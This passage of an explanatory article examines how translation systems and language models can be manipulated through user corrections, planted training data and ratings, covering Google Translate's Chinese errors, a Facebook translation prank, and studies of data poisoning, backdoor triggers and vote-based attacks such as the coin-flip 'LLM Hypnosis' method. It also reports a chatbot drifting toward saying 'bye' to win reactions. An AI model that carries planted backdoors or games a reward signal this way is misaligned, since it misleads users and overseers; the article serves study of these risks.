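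Google now has a notice for such disputes, "Contains disputed language," which it says may appear when users report a translation as incorrect, among other reasons. A coordinated group could try to trigger the notice on a correct translation, but Google doesn't say how many reports that would take.

### What changing the sentence reveals

While a translation service still produces an error, anyone can change the input slightly to test where the error comes from, a test that was missing for *Daesh*. If the error also appears in similar sentences, it is probably in the model and not in a stored correction, whether the model learned it from ordinary training data or from planted examples.

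Users recorded the Hong Kong reversal for at least eight different English texts. Mothership got it with "So sad to see Hong Kong become China" and with "Upset" in place of "So sad". AFP's sentence began "I am sad" and included "part of China". Lin typed "HongKong" as one word. On 21 June, a forum user wrote that tests on the morning of the error had produced wrong translations of "so sad to see Hong Kong becomes China" and of versions with "so unhappy", with "so upset" and with Tibet in place of Hong Kong.

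A fault in the model is a much simpler explanation than a group submitting false corrections. The group would have needed a separate stored correction for each of these texts, including ungrammatical ones that hardly anyone types. If each correction took the 1,000 suggestions that Microsoft's executive mentioned for Bing, the group would have had to submit 8,000. Even if Google's store of corrections ignored differences in spacing and grammar, "upset" and "Tibet" would still have needed their own entries.

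The forum user instead suspected that somebody had targeted Hong Kong and Tibet, because the same sentence came out correctly with "United States" in place of "Hong Kong", and with "England" in place of "China". AFP, however, reproduced the error with some other combinations of countries and territories.

A model can also treat place names differently without anyone having targeted them. In a comment on Language Log's *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), the linguist Mark Liberman suggested that the system was favouring word sequences that are frequent in Chinese. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "happy to see Hong Kong become part of China" is 200 times as common in Chinese text as the same sentence with "sad". If the word "sad" in the English source makes the correct version 50 times more likely, the odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of "happy", and the translation is wrong. For the United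 States, the initial odds might be only 5 to 1 for "happy", and the same word would change them to 10 to 1 for "sad". A neural model does not calculate these two factors separately, but its training can have a similar effect. Chinese state media have celebrated Hong Kong's return to China for decades, so a strong imbalance in the text is plausible.

The most informative tests come from the "promise" case. On 18 January 2021, after Google had corrected the original phrase, a Language Log reader called ~flow tried five endings with several subjects:

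| Ending | China | America | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaks promise | correct | correct | correct |
| breaks promises | reversed | reversed | correct |
| breaks its promise | reversed | reversed | correct |
| breaks a promise | reversed | correct | correct |
| breaks another promise | correct | correct | correct |

Russia had three reversals out of five, the same as China. Two days earlier, another reader, David Cowhig, had found that Xi Jinping and Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, both "kept" their promises in translation, while Donald Trump and "Bald Eagle" broke theirs. A group working for Beijing would have had no reason to make America or Tsai look better. Cowhig saw a slight bias towards China and Taiwan in his results but concluded that the cause was probably technical, and the wider set of tests supports that conclusion.

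In the table, "China breaks promise" was already correct while three close variants were still wrong, so Google's engineers may have overridden the translation of that one phrase before they dealt with the underlying fault. An override would also explain how Google fixed the Hong Kong sentence within hours, which is too fast to retrain a large model. Because Google can override a translation quickly whatever caused the error, the quick repair does not support the forum user's conclusion that something had been done deliberately.

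### What the test leaves open

The test is better at ruling out a stored correction than at proving one. Neural models are erratic, and Cowhig got a reversal for "Panda breaks promise" but not for "Panda breaks its promise", so an error confined to a single text may still come from the model.

The test also does not show why a model learned an error. If a group had submitted thousands of false translations and Google had trained on them, the reversal could have spread to "upset" and Tibet just as an accidental one would. Planted web pages could have had the same effect. To find the cause, an investigator would need the training data and its sources, or at least a record of how the service translated the sentence before and after each new model. Only Google could have this information. Outsiders had to rely on their own tests, which they ran at different times while Google was changing the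 system.

The "Mordor" and "AIDS" cases are harder to judge because the reports give only single words and short phrases. A model that had simply learned to replace "AIDS" with "CPC" should have turned "AIDS patient" into "CPC patient". The actual output, "Wuhan resident", looks more like a separate entry, which would fit stored corrections, but it would also fit a model guessing at input in the wrong language. Liberman noted that the influence of common target-language phrases is most obvious when the input is a string of random characters, and Chinese text may be almost equivalent to that for a model set to translate from English.

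### How the explanations compare

Ordinary translation errors explain most of the evidence in Chinese. Victor Mair, a Language Log contributor, objected that the Hong Kong translation was smooth and proper, "not a mishmash". But neural systems often produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Another reader had used Google to translate into French a sentence that mistakenly began "Barring no major revelations from the FBI". The French version dropped the "no", which gave the sentence the meaning the writer had presumably intended. The system had replaced an unusual statement with a more common one, as it may have done with "sad to see" and "breaks promises".

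The system seems to have mistranslated the 2020 slogan because it mishandled the idiom "down with". When Taiwan News entered "Down with the 50-cent Party", using a nickname for people paid to defend Beijing online, the translation was 與50美分的聚會, roughly "a party with 50 cents". The Chinese translations of "Down with the Communists" and "Down with the Communist Bandits" also contain a word for "with" and nothing for "down". The same error would explain all three translations, including the one about 50 cents, which would have been useless as propaganda.

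Patterns in web text could have caused the "Mordor" error, since Ukrainians were already using the term, and may have contributed to the Hong Kong one. Such patterns can be accidental, but one Language Log reader suggested that somebody could plant them by putting false translations on web pages for Google to collect. Nobody has pointed to such pages in any of these cases.

It is reasonable to suspect coordinated suggestions because Google was inviting corrections from everyone throughout this period, and the people who wanted these translations changed would have been easy to organise. This explanation is least convincing for the Hong Kong and "promise" errors, which appeared across many sentences, and most plausible for "Mordor", where existing jokes replaced names. Even for "Mordor", the only evidence is that the errors fit the pattern coordinated suggestions would produce.

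An insider could have produced any of these errors, even one that looks like an ordinary fault, so varying the sentence can't rule out an insider. Andrew Usher, another Language Log reader, thought that only a Google employee could cause such an error on purpose. Two other readers pointed out that Google accepts corrections from the public. Nobody has identified an employee who did it, and the 2025 story about an engineer calling for help was only a rumour.

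Google's standard statement fits several of these explanations, because a translation submitted by a user is also an "existing translation". Google worded its statement differently after complaints about an Arabic entry that illustrated the word for "plan" with a phrase about planning to blow up a car. It named patterns from existing translations "as well as user queries", according to MultiLingual's *Following outcry, Google Translate removes offensive example phrase for Arabic entry*. Queries are the text people enter to be translated, so they differ from corrections, but users supply both. No published inquiry has confirmed that coordinated suggestions caused any of the Google errors. In a letter mainly about YouTube, Senator Hawley (2020) asked Google what it had done to stop the Chinese Communist Party from manipulating its algorithms, but his questions are not evidence of manipulation.

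### Facebook's Turkish interface

There is much better evidence that a group manipulated Facebook's translations in July 2010. Facebook had asked users to translate the site's own buttons and messages. Users suggested translations and voted on them, and the versions with the most votes went live, according to Adweek's *Tutorial*. *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* (2009) reports that more than 25,000 Turkish users had added the translation application.

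Members of the Turkish forum İnci Sözlük agreed on false translations for Facebook and voted for them together. According to The Register's *Turkish pranksters load Facebook Translate with swears* (2010), they replaced the Turkish for "Like" with an obscenity and turned an error message about the recipient being offline into an insult about the size of the user's penis. Facebook's software accepted the changes automatically once they had enough votes, according to Softpedia's *Turkish system messages poisoned with bad words* (2010). Staff then reversed them, and the translation application went offline for several languages. None of the reports gives the number of votes the group needed.

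Later that year, the name "inci" appeared in Facebook's Latin American Spanish interface, along with more obscenities (Gawker's *Did Facebook Just Get Hacked?* describes several). Cluley's *Happy bitchday from Facebook* reports that Spanish-speaking users also saw "fuck you bitches" in place of the usual birthday reminder. Each false translation reached many users because Facebook stored its messages as templates with gaps for names and other details, as Facebook's *Names in translation and social language modeling* describes. A group that changed the translation of "[name] commented on [name]'s photo" changed every such notice in that language.

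Facebook used no translation model for these messages. Users had submitted every wording that appeared, so the errors could not have been learned by a model. Reporters also knew the voting rule, the forum where the group had organised, and the wordings before and after the attack. In the Google cases, only the wordings are public. Facebook's system worked much like a store of corrections for a fixed list of texts. The group succeeded in Turkish even though thousands of honest volunteers had signed up. The Spanish attack succeeded months after Facebook had dealt with the Turkish one, so any changes the company made in between were not enough to prevent it.

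## Corrections used as training data

Facebook's users saw the exact wording the group had submitted. When a translation service instead uses corrections as training data, users see the output of a later model trained on those corrections and a much larger collection of ordinary translations.

### From a correction to a released model

Suppose the service accepts the riverbank correction and adds "The bank was steep" and *Das Ufer war steil* to its parallel data. Software then filters the collection, typically removing pairs in the wrong language and pairs whose two sides differ too much in length. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a contest-winning German–English system using its original filtering rules, which dropped sentences of more than 250 words and pairs with one side more than one and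 a half times as long as the other. A false translation of normal length passes such rules.

Developers often remove duplicates too. If they keep one copy of each pair, a thousand identical submissions become a single training example. Repeating a submission therefore achieves almost nothing here, although it is the best way to win a vote in a store of corrections.

The developers then mix the corrections with the rest of the parallel data. They may give corrections extra weight because people wrote them to fix mistakes, but this increases the influence of false corrections as much as honest ones. If there are N ordinary pairs and K corrections, and each correction is used w times as often as an ordinary pair, corrections make up wK/(N + wK) of the training examples. With 30 million ordinary pairs and 100,000 corrections, that is 0.3% at equal weight and 3.2% at a weight of ten.

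During training, the software adjusts the model slightly after each small batch of pairs. One pair has little effect, but many small adjustments in the same direction add up. Developers can train a new model from scratch on all the data, or they can *fine-tune* an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller and usually more specialised set.

Before release, developers compare the new model with the old one on a set of test sentences. They often use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences in the output match those in human translations. Two of the test sets Xu and colleagues used had 2,213 and 1,570 sentences. A change in how the model translates a single phrase hardly affects the score for a whole set, and the phrase may not occur in the set at all.

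### Why rare phrases have less protection

An attacker who supplies 0.02% of a training set of 5 million sentence pairs supplies 1,000 pairs. Their effect depends on how often the phrase he is attacking occurs in the rest of the set. If 99,000 other pairs contain the phrase with its correct translation, his pairs are 1% of the examples, but if the phrase is a village name that occurs in only 50 other pairs, his are 95% of them.

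If the training data contains p planted and c correct examples of the targeted phrase, the attacker's share of those examples is p/(p + c). His poisoning rate across all training pairs is 0.02% in both cases. The millions of pairs without the phrase lower that rate, but they do little to train the model to produce the correct translation.

For a neural model, p/(p + c) is only a rough guide, because the model may produce a minority translation in sentences that resemble the planted ones.

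Common phrases are better protected here than in a store of corrections, because ordinary documents supply correct translations of them even if no user does. A name that is just becoming known abroad doesn't have this protection yet, so a group could supply most of the examples of it in the next training set.

### False translations in parallel data

In experiments first released in 2020, Xu and colleagues tried to change two German-to-English translations so that "immigrant" became "illegal immigrant" and "help refugees" became "stop refugees". They counted an attempt as successful only when the model produced the exact false phrase.

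The researchers started with a small training set of about 197,000 sentence pairs from transcripts of talks and removed the 33 that mentioned immigrants. None of the pairs contained "help refugees". With no correct examples in the training set, 16 planted pairs produced a false translation in more than 60% of test sentences. With 32 planted pairs, or 0.016% of the data, the attack succeeded at least 65% of the time. When the researchers added 16 correct examples for "immigrant", they had to plant about twice as many false ones to keep the success rate near 80%.

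The attack's success rate depended on the number of planted and correct examples, not just their ratio. With equal numbers of each, the attack succeeded more often as both numbers rose from 16 to 128 and then to 1,024.

The researchers then rebuilt the German–English system that had won a 2019 translation contest. It had 29.6 million training pairs, of which 6,356 contained "immigrant" with its correct translation. The table gives the success rates and BLEU scores they reported. The two percentages of planted pairs are calculated from their counts.

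| Planted pairs | Share of all training pairs | Share of pairs with the phrase | Success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.002% | 7% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 14% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 24% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

A poisoning rate of 0.007% amounts to about a quarter of the examples with the phrase. It is surprising that a quarter was enough, because a system that followed the majority would have kept the correct translation. The test design may have helped the attack. The researchers drew the planted sentences and the test sentences from the same pool, and they removed 3,512 correct examples from the training data because these were also in the pool. The planted sentences may therefore have resembled the test sentences more than the remaining correct examples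 did. The success rate could be lower on a public service, where people type all kinds of sentences.

As the table shows, general quality hardly changed. In the smaller experiments, the planted pairs improved BLEU on sentences about immigrants, probably because they gave the model more training examples on that subject. A developer who judges data sources by their effect on quality might therefore trust the poisoned source more.

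Better models were also easier to attack. Of the three designs Xu and colleagues compared, the Transformer had the best BLEU score and learned the false translation most readily, while the weakest translator was the least susceptible. Today's large language models are also based on the Transformer, so there is no reason to expect that better translation quality alone has solved the problem.

### False text in one language

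Developers usually have far more text in one language than parallel data. *Back-translation* turns this text into training pairs. To improve a German-to-English model, developers have a second model translate English sentences into German, then add each machine-made German sentence and its English original to the training data as a pair. The English sentence, which may come from any web page, serves as the correct translation.

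Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, planted false text among the English sentences. One of their aims was to make the model translate "Albert Einstein" as "dopey Albert Einstein". This is harder than planting a false pair, because the second model usually translates the insult into German too, which makes the pair a correct translation. The pair does damage only when the second model leaves the insult out, so that the German sentence has "Albert Einstein" where the English one has "dopey Albert Einstein".

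The researchers tried a simple version, which planted sentences regardless of what the second model did with them, and a selective version, which relied on that model's omissions. They first used about 200,000 parallel pairs and 200,000 English sentences, and planted 1,024 more. With the simple version, "dopey" appeared before Einstein's name in 69% of test sentences and Van Gogh was called a madman in 92%, but "flat earth" appeared in only 3%. The clean data contained "earth" 342 times and "flat" 293 times, but "Einstein" only 21 times and "dopey" once. The selective version produced "flat earth" in 40% of test sentences.

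The larger test used 5 million parallel pairs and 5 million English sentences as training data. Wang and colleagues again planted 1,024 sentences, which made up 0.02% of the English text, their often-quoted figure, and 0.01% of all the training data. At this size, the simple version's success rate fell to 0.7%. The selective version began to have an effect at 256 sentences. With 1,024, it succeeded 43% of the time even when the researchers gave the clean parallel data eight times its normal weight. General translation quality did not suffer, with a BLEU score of 33.5 for the attacked model and 33.1 for a clean one.

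The 0.02% figure therefore applies to carefully selected sentences and a name that was fairly rare in the data. A crowd that just posted insults on web pages would have had results more like those of the simple version. Back-translation matters less for correction forms because the user supplies both the source text and the translation, so a false pair does not require a second model to make a mistake.

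### What a test of a real service would need

Both attacks were tested on research systems. Xu and colleagues call theirs "production-scale", referring to its size and design, but they trained it themselves and put the false pairs directly into the data. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate only to replace the second model in back-translation, and did not try to change Google's translations. The attack worked almost as well as with the original second model, so an attacker would not need access to the developers' own.

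Neither study included a correction form, but Xu and colleagues separately tested the collection stage using copies of news pages from the UN refugee agency. A program that finds parallel sentences on websites picked up 35% of the 144 false pairs they had inserted, compared with 42% of the correct pairs inserted as a control. Correction forms differ from websites because the owner of a form can see which account sent each correction, limit how many it takes from one account, and leave the whole collection out of training. A form also has an advantage for an attacker, whose text goes straight to the service instead of having to be found by a web crawler (a program that collects pages automatically).

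Suppose a service gave corrections and ordinary pairs equal weight in training, had the same data as the 2019 contest system, and used a filter that let through 35% of false pairs. A group would then need to submit roughly 5,850 different false pairs to get 2,048 into the training data. For a group of 1,000 people, that is about six each, and by Niu's figures the average Google volunteer contributed several times as many in a year. An acceptance threshold, manual review, or a larger training set with more correct examples would raise the number of pairs needed. No service has published enough about its corrections to allow a better estimate. The experiments make planted training data a possible cause of errors like those in Google's Chinese translations, but they are not evidence that it caused them.

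These results are also dated. The models were designed for contests in 2018 and 2019, and each translated in one direction between two languages. Many services have since moved to models that handle dozens or hundreds of languages, or to large language models.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Researchers long described the strength of a poisoning attack by its share of the training data. On that view, attacks become impractical as models grow, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (a British AI research centre) and two universities.

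The researchers planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was an artificial string of characters, and the model was supposed to produce gibberish after it. They trained 72 models from scratch. The smallest had 600 million internal values and, in the standard setup, learned from about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest had 13 billion values and learned from 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

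The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest model. In a second experiment, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share.

This is consistent with the protection that common phrases had in the translation experiments. A common phrase is better protected as the training set grows because the set contains more correct translations of it. Ordinary text hardly ever contains an artificial trigger, so a larger training set adds almost no examples that compete with the poisoned ones. The translation experiments with no correct examples were similar, and a small number of planted pairs was enough in those too. Adding text on other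 subjects therefore does little to protect a rare name.

The figure of 250 documents does not apply to user corrections. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a short correction and its source might have 30 together. The 250 documents therefore contain as much text as about 14,000 such corrections, though volume may be the wrong comparison. Producing gibberish is also a different task from mistranslating one phrase. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, but they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

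Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied that later training and how an attacker could get text into the data by posting comments on other people's websites. In a sample of more than 180,000 web pages, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these figures gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, planting 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which would call for automated accounts. The filters kept only pages mainly in English, so the rate for text in two languages could be quite different.

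Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted statements that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and this shifted the models' preferences. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean examples of instructions and good answers, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect, while one about eleven times as large kept less than 15%. If translation behaves in the same way, false text from the web would have less influence on a finished translation model than on the language model it was built from. Nobody in these studies measured that, and false corrections could also enter during fine-tuning, when less training remains to weaken their effect.

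### From one language to another

A multilingual model shares most of its parameters across languages, so examples in one language can change translations in another. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 98.78 million sentence pairs in English and five Asian languages. They planted 1,024 false pairs in the Malay–Javanese data, then tested translation from Indonesian into English, a language pair with much more clean data.

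Two of the three ways of planting pairs produced the false translation in about 13% of Indonesian–English test sentences and barely changed quality scores. The third reached 20%, but it also reduced the BLEU score for Malay–Javanese from 16.0 to 11.2, a drop developers would be more likely to notice. Planting more pairs increased the success rate for Malay–Javanese but made little difference for Indonesian–English.

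The effect spread mainly through words that the languages spell alike. Malay and Indonesian are closely related and share an alphabet. When the researchers planted Tamil words in the Tamil–Javanese data, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time for that pair and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It had no effect on translation from English into Indonesian, because the planted words were in Tamil script and never appeared in the English–Indonesian data.

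Shared spelling can also protect a word. Numbers and many names look the same in all languages that use the Latin alphabet, so correct examples from all those languages compete with the planted pairs. In tests with 4,096 planted pairs, ten attacks that replaced one number with another, such as 13 with 73, succeeded in an average of 3% of Indonesian–English translations. Ten attacks on Indonesian nouns that Malay does not use, such as changing the word for "slingshot" to "snowfall", succeeded in an average of 32%. A well-known person's name should therefore be harder to attack than a word with few examples in any language.

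Developers often increase the weight of small languages in training, because otherwise the model would get very little training on them. In a common method, the chance of picking a pair from a language combination with a share s of the data is proportional to s^(1/T), where T is usually greater than 1. Wang and colleagues used T = 1.5. With that value, if one combination has 99% of the data and another has 1%, the smaller one supplies about 4.5% of the examples used in training. Honest and false examples in that combination are both picked about four and a half times as often as they would be without the added weight.

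This matters for user corrections because services have most needed volunteers for small languages. A group could face little competition in such a language and still have some effect on a larger one. The experiment only partly tests that possibility. It covered six languages, while a public service may cover hundreds, and Malay–Javanese has more data than a combination of small languages would. Wang and colleagues also used a conventional translation model and planted the pairs in the data themselves.

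Research on large language models has found stronger transfer between languages. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the instruction examples for one or two languages and tested the trigger in others. The average success rate across 26 languages was 99%, and more capable models were more susceptible. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that poisoned examples in a single language were enough to affect OpenAI's GPT-4o in dozens of languages. According to *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025), how far a backdoor spreads depends on the model's design. All three works concern backdoors with a trigger chosen by the attacker. A false translation of an ordinary word would have to compete with correct uses of that word, so the 99% rate is weak evidence of what a group could achieve with corrections.

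### Fine-tuning on a small set of corrections

A company can fine-tune its current model on new corrections to avoid repeating months of training, but a much smaller set of examples then has a much larger effect on the model.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished 2019 contest system on the 197,000 pairs from talks, with 32 false pairs among them. The false translation appeared in nearly 80% of test sentences. When they trained the same system from scratch on all its data, the false translation appeared in only 53% of test sentences, even with 2,048 false pairs.

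Correct examples from earlier training gave little protection against the attack. In tests with a smaller model, Xu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often when the model had learned from the correct examples before fine-tuning than when the same examples were mixed in with the false pairs. Fine-tuning had largely overwritten what the model knew about the phrase. It also overwrote false translations learned earlier, so whoever supplies the last set of examples with the phrase has a large advantage. After fine-tuning on data with correct examples, those false translations appeared in at most 3% of test sentences on average.

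Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also matters most in fine-tuning language models. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Varying the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the success rate. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, where the poisoned data changed only the researchers' own copy of the model.

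Adding clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 600 examples in which someone called Michael asked for a bird's name and was given one no longer in use. The model then answered Michael's other questions in a 19th-century manner about 8% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice was given a modern name, the rate for Michael rose to 72%, while the rate for other names stayed low. The model had apparently learned from the contrast to give old-fashioned answers only to Michael.

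Clarke and colleagues did not test translation, and their result concerns a general style that the model picked up indirectly. But unlike correct translations of an attacked phrase, none of the clean examples in their experiment contained the trigger. Honest corrections of other phrases would be like the examples with James and Alice. They would not compete with a false translation, and might help the model connect that translation with the attacked phrase alone.

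A training set made up only of user corrections would contain hardly any correct examples of phrases the service already translates well, because people correct translations they think are wrong. If a group submitted 32 different sentences with a false name for a country, these could be the only examples in the set that name the country. Developers can add correct examples by fine-tuning on ordinary parallel data at the same time, but each honest correction then has less effect.

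The smallest sets are likely to belong to individual customers. A company that fine-tunes a translation model on a few thousand corrections from visitors to its website might have only a handful of examples for most product names. A few false corrections could then change how the model translates one of those names, but only for people who read that company's translations.

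## Ratings used as a training signal

When users click "good" or "poor" under a translation, the service can train its model to produce more translations like those rated good and fewer like those rated poor. The users supply no wording, so the service has no sentence pair to add to its parallel data.

### How a click changes a model

The technique is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from scores for its own output, called *rewards*, instead of from correct answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

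Users rate only a small fraction of what they read, so a company can train a second model, the *reward model*, on the ratings it has and use it to predict how users would rate any other output. Two newer methods don't use a reward model. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns directly from single responses that users marked as good or bad. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs in which users preferred one response to the other. A "poor" click followed by a suggested edit would give a translation service such a pair, with the edit as the preferred translation.

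In the basic version with a reward, training looks for the model that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

over source texts x and the model's own translations y. Here r is the reward, p is the probability that the new model gives a translation, and p₀ is the probability that the old model gave it. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the old model, and β sets its size. Without the penalty, the model could put all its probability on whatever the reward model happened to overrate.

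With only two possible translations, A and B, the best solution multiplies the old odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

### A group and one phrase

The usual Spanish name for the Falkland Islands is *Islas Malvinas*. Suppose a group wants a translation service to write *Islas Falkland* instead, and the old model gives *Islas Malvinas* a probability of 90% and *Islas Falkland* 10%. A "good" click counts as 1 and a "poor" click as 0, each translation's reward is its average rating, and β is 0.2. Honest users have given *Islas Malvinas* 90 "good" clicks and 10 "poor" ones, and *Islas Falkland* five of each. The group then adds its own clicks.

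| Ratings used in training | Reward for *Malvinas* | Reward for *Falkland* | New probability of *Falkland* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| Plus 200 "poor" clicks on *Malvinas* | 0.30 | 0.50 | 23% |
| Plus 40 "good" clicks on *Falkland* as well | 0.30 | 0.90 | 69% |

The 240 clicks make *Islas Falkland* the more probable name, although nobody typed it into a correction form. The 200 "poor" clicks are not enough alone. The 40 "good" clicks are harder to get, because a service normally shows only its most probable translation, and users can rate only what they see. The group would have to find longer sentences in which the model already writes *Islas Falkland* and rate those "good".

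If β were 1 instead of 0.2, the same clicks would leave *Islas Malvinas* at 83%. Outsiders don't know what β a service uses, or how much weight it gives to ratings relative to its other rewards.

Users cannot use ratings to train the model to produce a slogan it would never write on its own. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.2, one round of training can multiply the odds of one translation against another by at most about 150. A slogan with a probability of one in a million would still appear less than once in 6,000 translations, and nobody would see it often enough to rate it.

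The example treats the phrase as having its own reward. A real reward model also generalises from ratings of other phrases, which could help or hinder the group.

### eBay's star ratings

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to train a translation model on real users' ratings. The shopping site eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and let users rate each translation from one to five stars. The researchers had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

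Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings had no correlation with the users' (−0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the annotators did not agree well with each other either. Another three annotators reviewed 2,000 user ratings and accepted only 42.3% of them, mostly the high ones. One title, for a packet of bean seeds, averaged one star from users and 4.66 from the annotators. Kreutzer and colleagues could not tell whether people were rating the translation, the product, the picture or the purchase. They also could not rule out ratings given "with an adversarial purpose".

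Training on the ratings did not help. The original model had a BLEU score of 28.38, while models trained on the star ratings and on randomly shuffled ratings both scored 28.19. BLEU rose to about 34 when the researchers ignored the stars and used the logged translations as ordinary training examples. Keeping only the five-star translations made no significant difference. The improvement came from seeing product titles, which the model's earlier training data lacked. One variant scored higher according to a reward model trained on the stars, but only because it overrated translations with serious faults.

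Honest ratings this noisy would do little to offset a group that always votes the same way. Such noise also gives a company little reason to train on ratings at all. According to Slator's *Facebook Patents Alternative to 'Expensive' BLEU*, Facebook's inventors also found that people gave inconsistent answers when asked to "rate" a translation and more consistent ones when asked whether it was usable. Another Facebook patent, *Machine translation output reranking*, proposes adjusting for people who always rate high or always rate low. This adjustment would not catch a group whose members rate most translations normally and lie about one.

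Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with user behaviour. When a Spanish-speaking user searched eBay and clicked on a translated title, they rewarded the model for using words from that user's query. The new model scored 68.1 out of 100 for matching queries, against 63.2 for one trained on the same titles without this reward, and its BLEU score of 34.5 was slightly higher too. Bittlingmayer, the former Google engineer, similarly told Slator in 2024 that the best feedback is "incidental". But incidental feedback can also be manipulated. In eBay's scheme, a group could search for the word it wanted and click on a result, which would give it more control over the wording than star ratings do. In a patent for Facebook, Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe a system that shows users several candidate translations, counts likes, shares and comments, and adjusts the model to favour the most popular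 candidate. Neither Facebook patent is evidence that the company used the design it describes.

### Teaching a chatbot false facts with upvotes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied how much a user could change a language model for everyone with only prompts and votes. The attacker can't write the model's answers, so he asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads and a false one on tails. He then gives the false statement a thumbs up and the true one a thumbs down. The coin flip matters because an answer that never appears can't get a vote, and because training changes a model little when it already gives the rewarded answer every time.

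In one experiment, the false statement was that a "wag" is an animal that lives in the African jungle. The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. When asked which of two statements about wags was correct, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% when the attacker also ended the coin-flip prompts with the question "What is a Wag?" The model's score on a short test of general knowledge did not meaningfully change.

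The attack also worked with false financial news. The untouched model picked the false headline 34% of the time, and the attack raised this to about 81%. With 100 poisoned answers among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments with poisoned documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback on other subjects does nothing to cancel the false votes. One person could cast all 200 votes, but if the service limited how much each account counts, the attack would need a group.

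The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. In the standard setup, its answers about wags and the stock market still reflected what it had learned before the attack. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned answers out of 10,000, false statements appeared in only 16% of free answers. The exception was insecure code, where 60% of the model's solutions skipped a security check after the standard 200 poisoned examples. The researchers think it is easier to shift a model towards something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

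A translation service writes its output freely rather than choosing between two printed options, so the free answers are the better comparison. Moving a model from *Islas Malvinas* to *Islas Falkland* resembles the code experiment, because the model can already produce both names. Getting it to translate a politician's name as an insult is more like teaching it about wags.

Hillel and colleagues also say that training with DPO had effects "comparable to KTO", but their numbers don't support this. Under DPO, the attack raised the rate of choosing the false statement by about 11%, and false statements appeared in 5% of free answers. The researchers simulated a chatbot's logs and did not attack any company's feedback system. They tested the coin-flip prompt on OpenAI's GPT-5, which gave the false statement 43% of the time, but they could not train that model on the votes.

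The prompt would be hard to use on a translation service, where the software is supposed to translate "Flip a coin" rather than follow it as an instruction. Language models sometimes respond to the text instead of translating it, as users of Google Translate's Advanced mode found when it answered their questions. With a conventional translation model, the attacker would have to look for source texts that happen to produce the wording he wants.

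### Ratings in chatbots with millions of users

Two companies have described what ratings did to chatbots that the public was using, in both cases without an attacker.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its Meta AI chatbot on the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that users can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers built a reward model from a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them than the original. It also scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, including replies in the middle of a conversation. Replies with "bye" had been about twice as likely as others to get a heart,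 because people often add one at the end of a chat.

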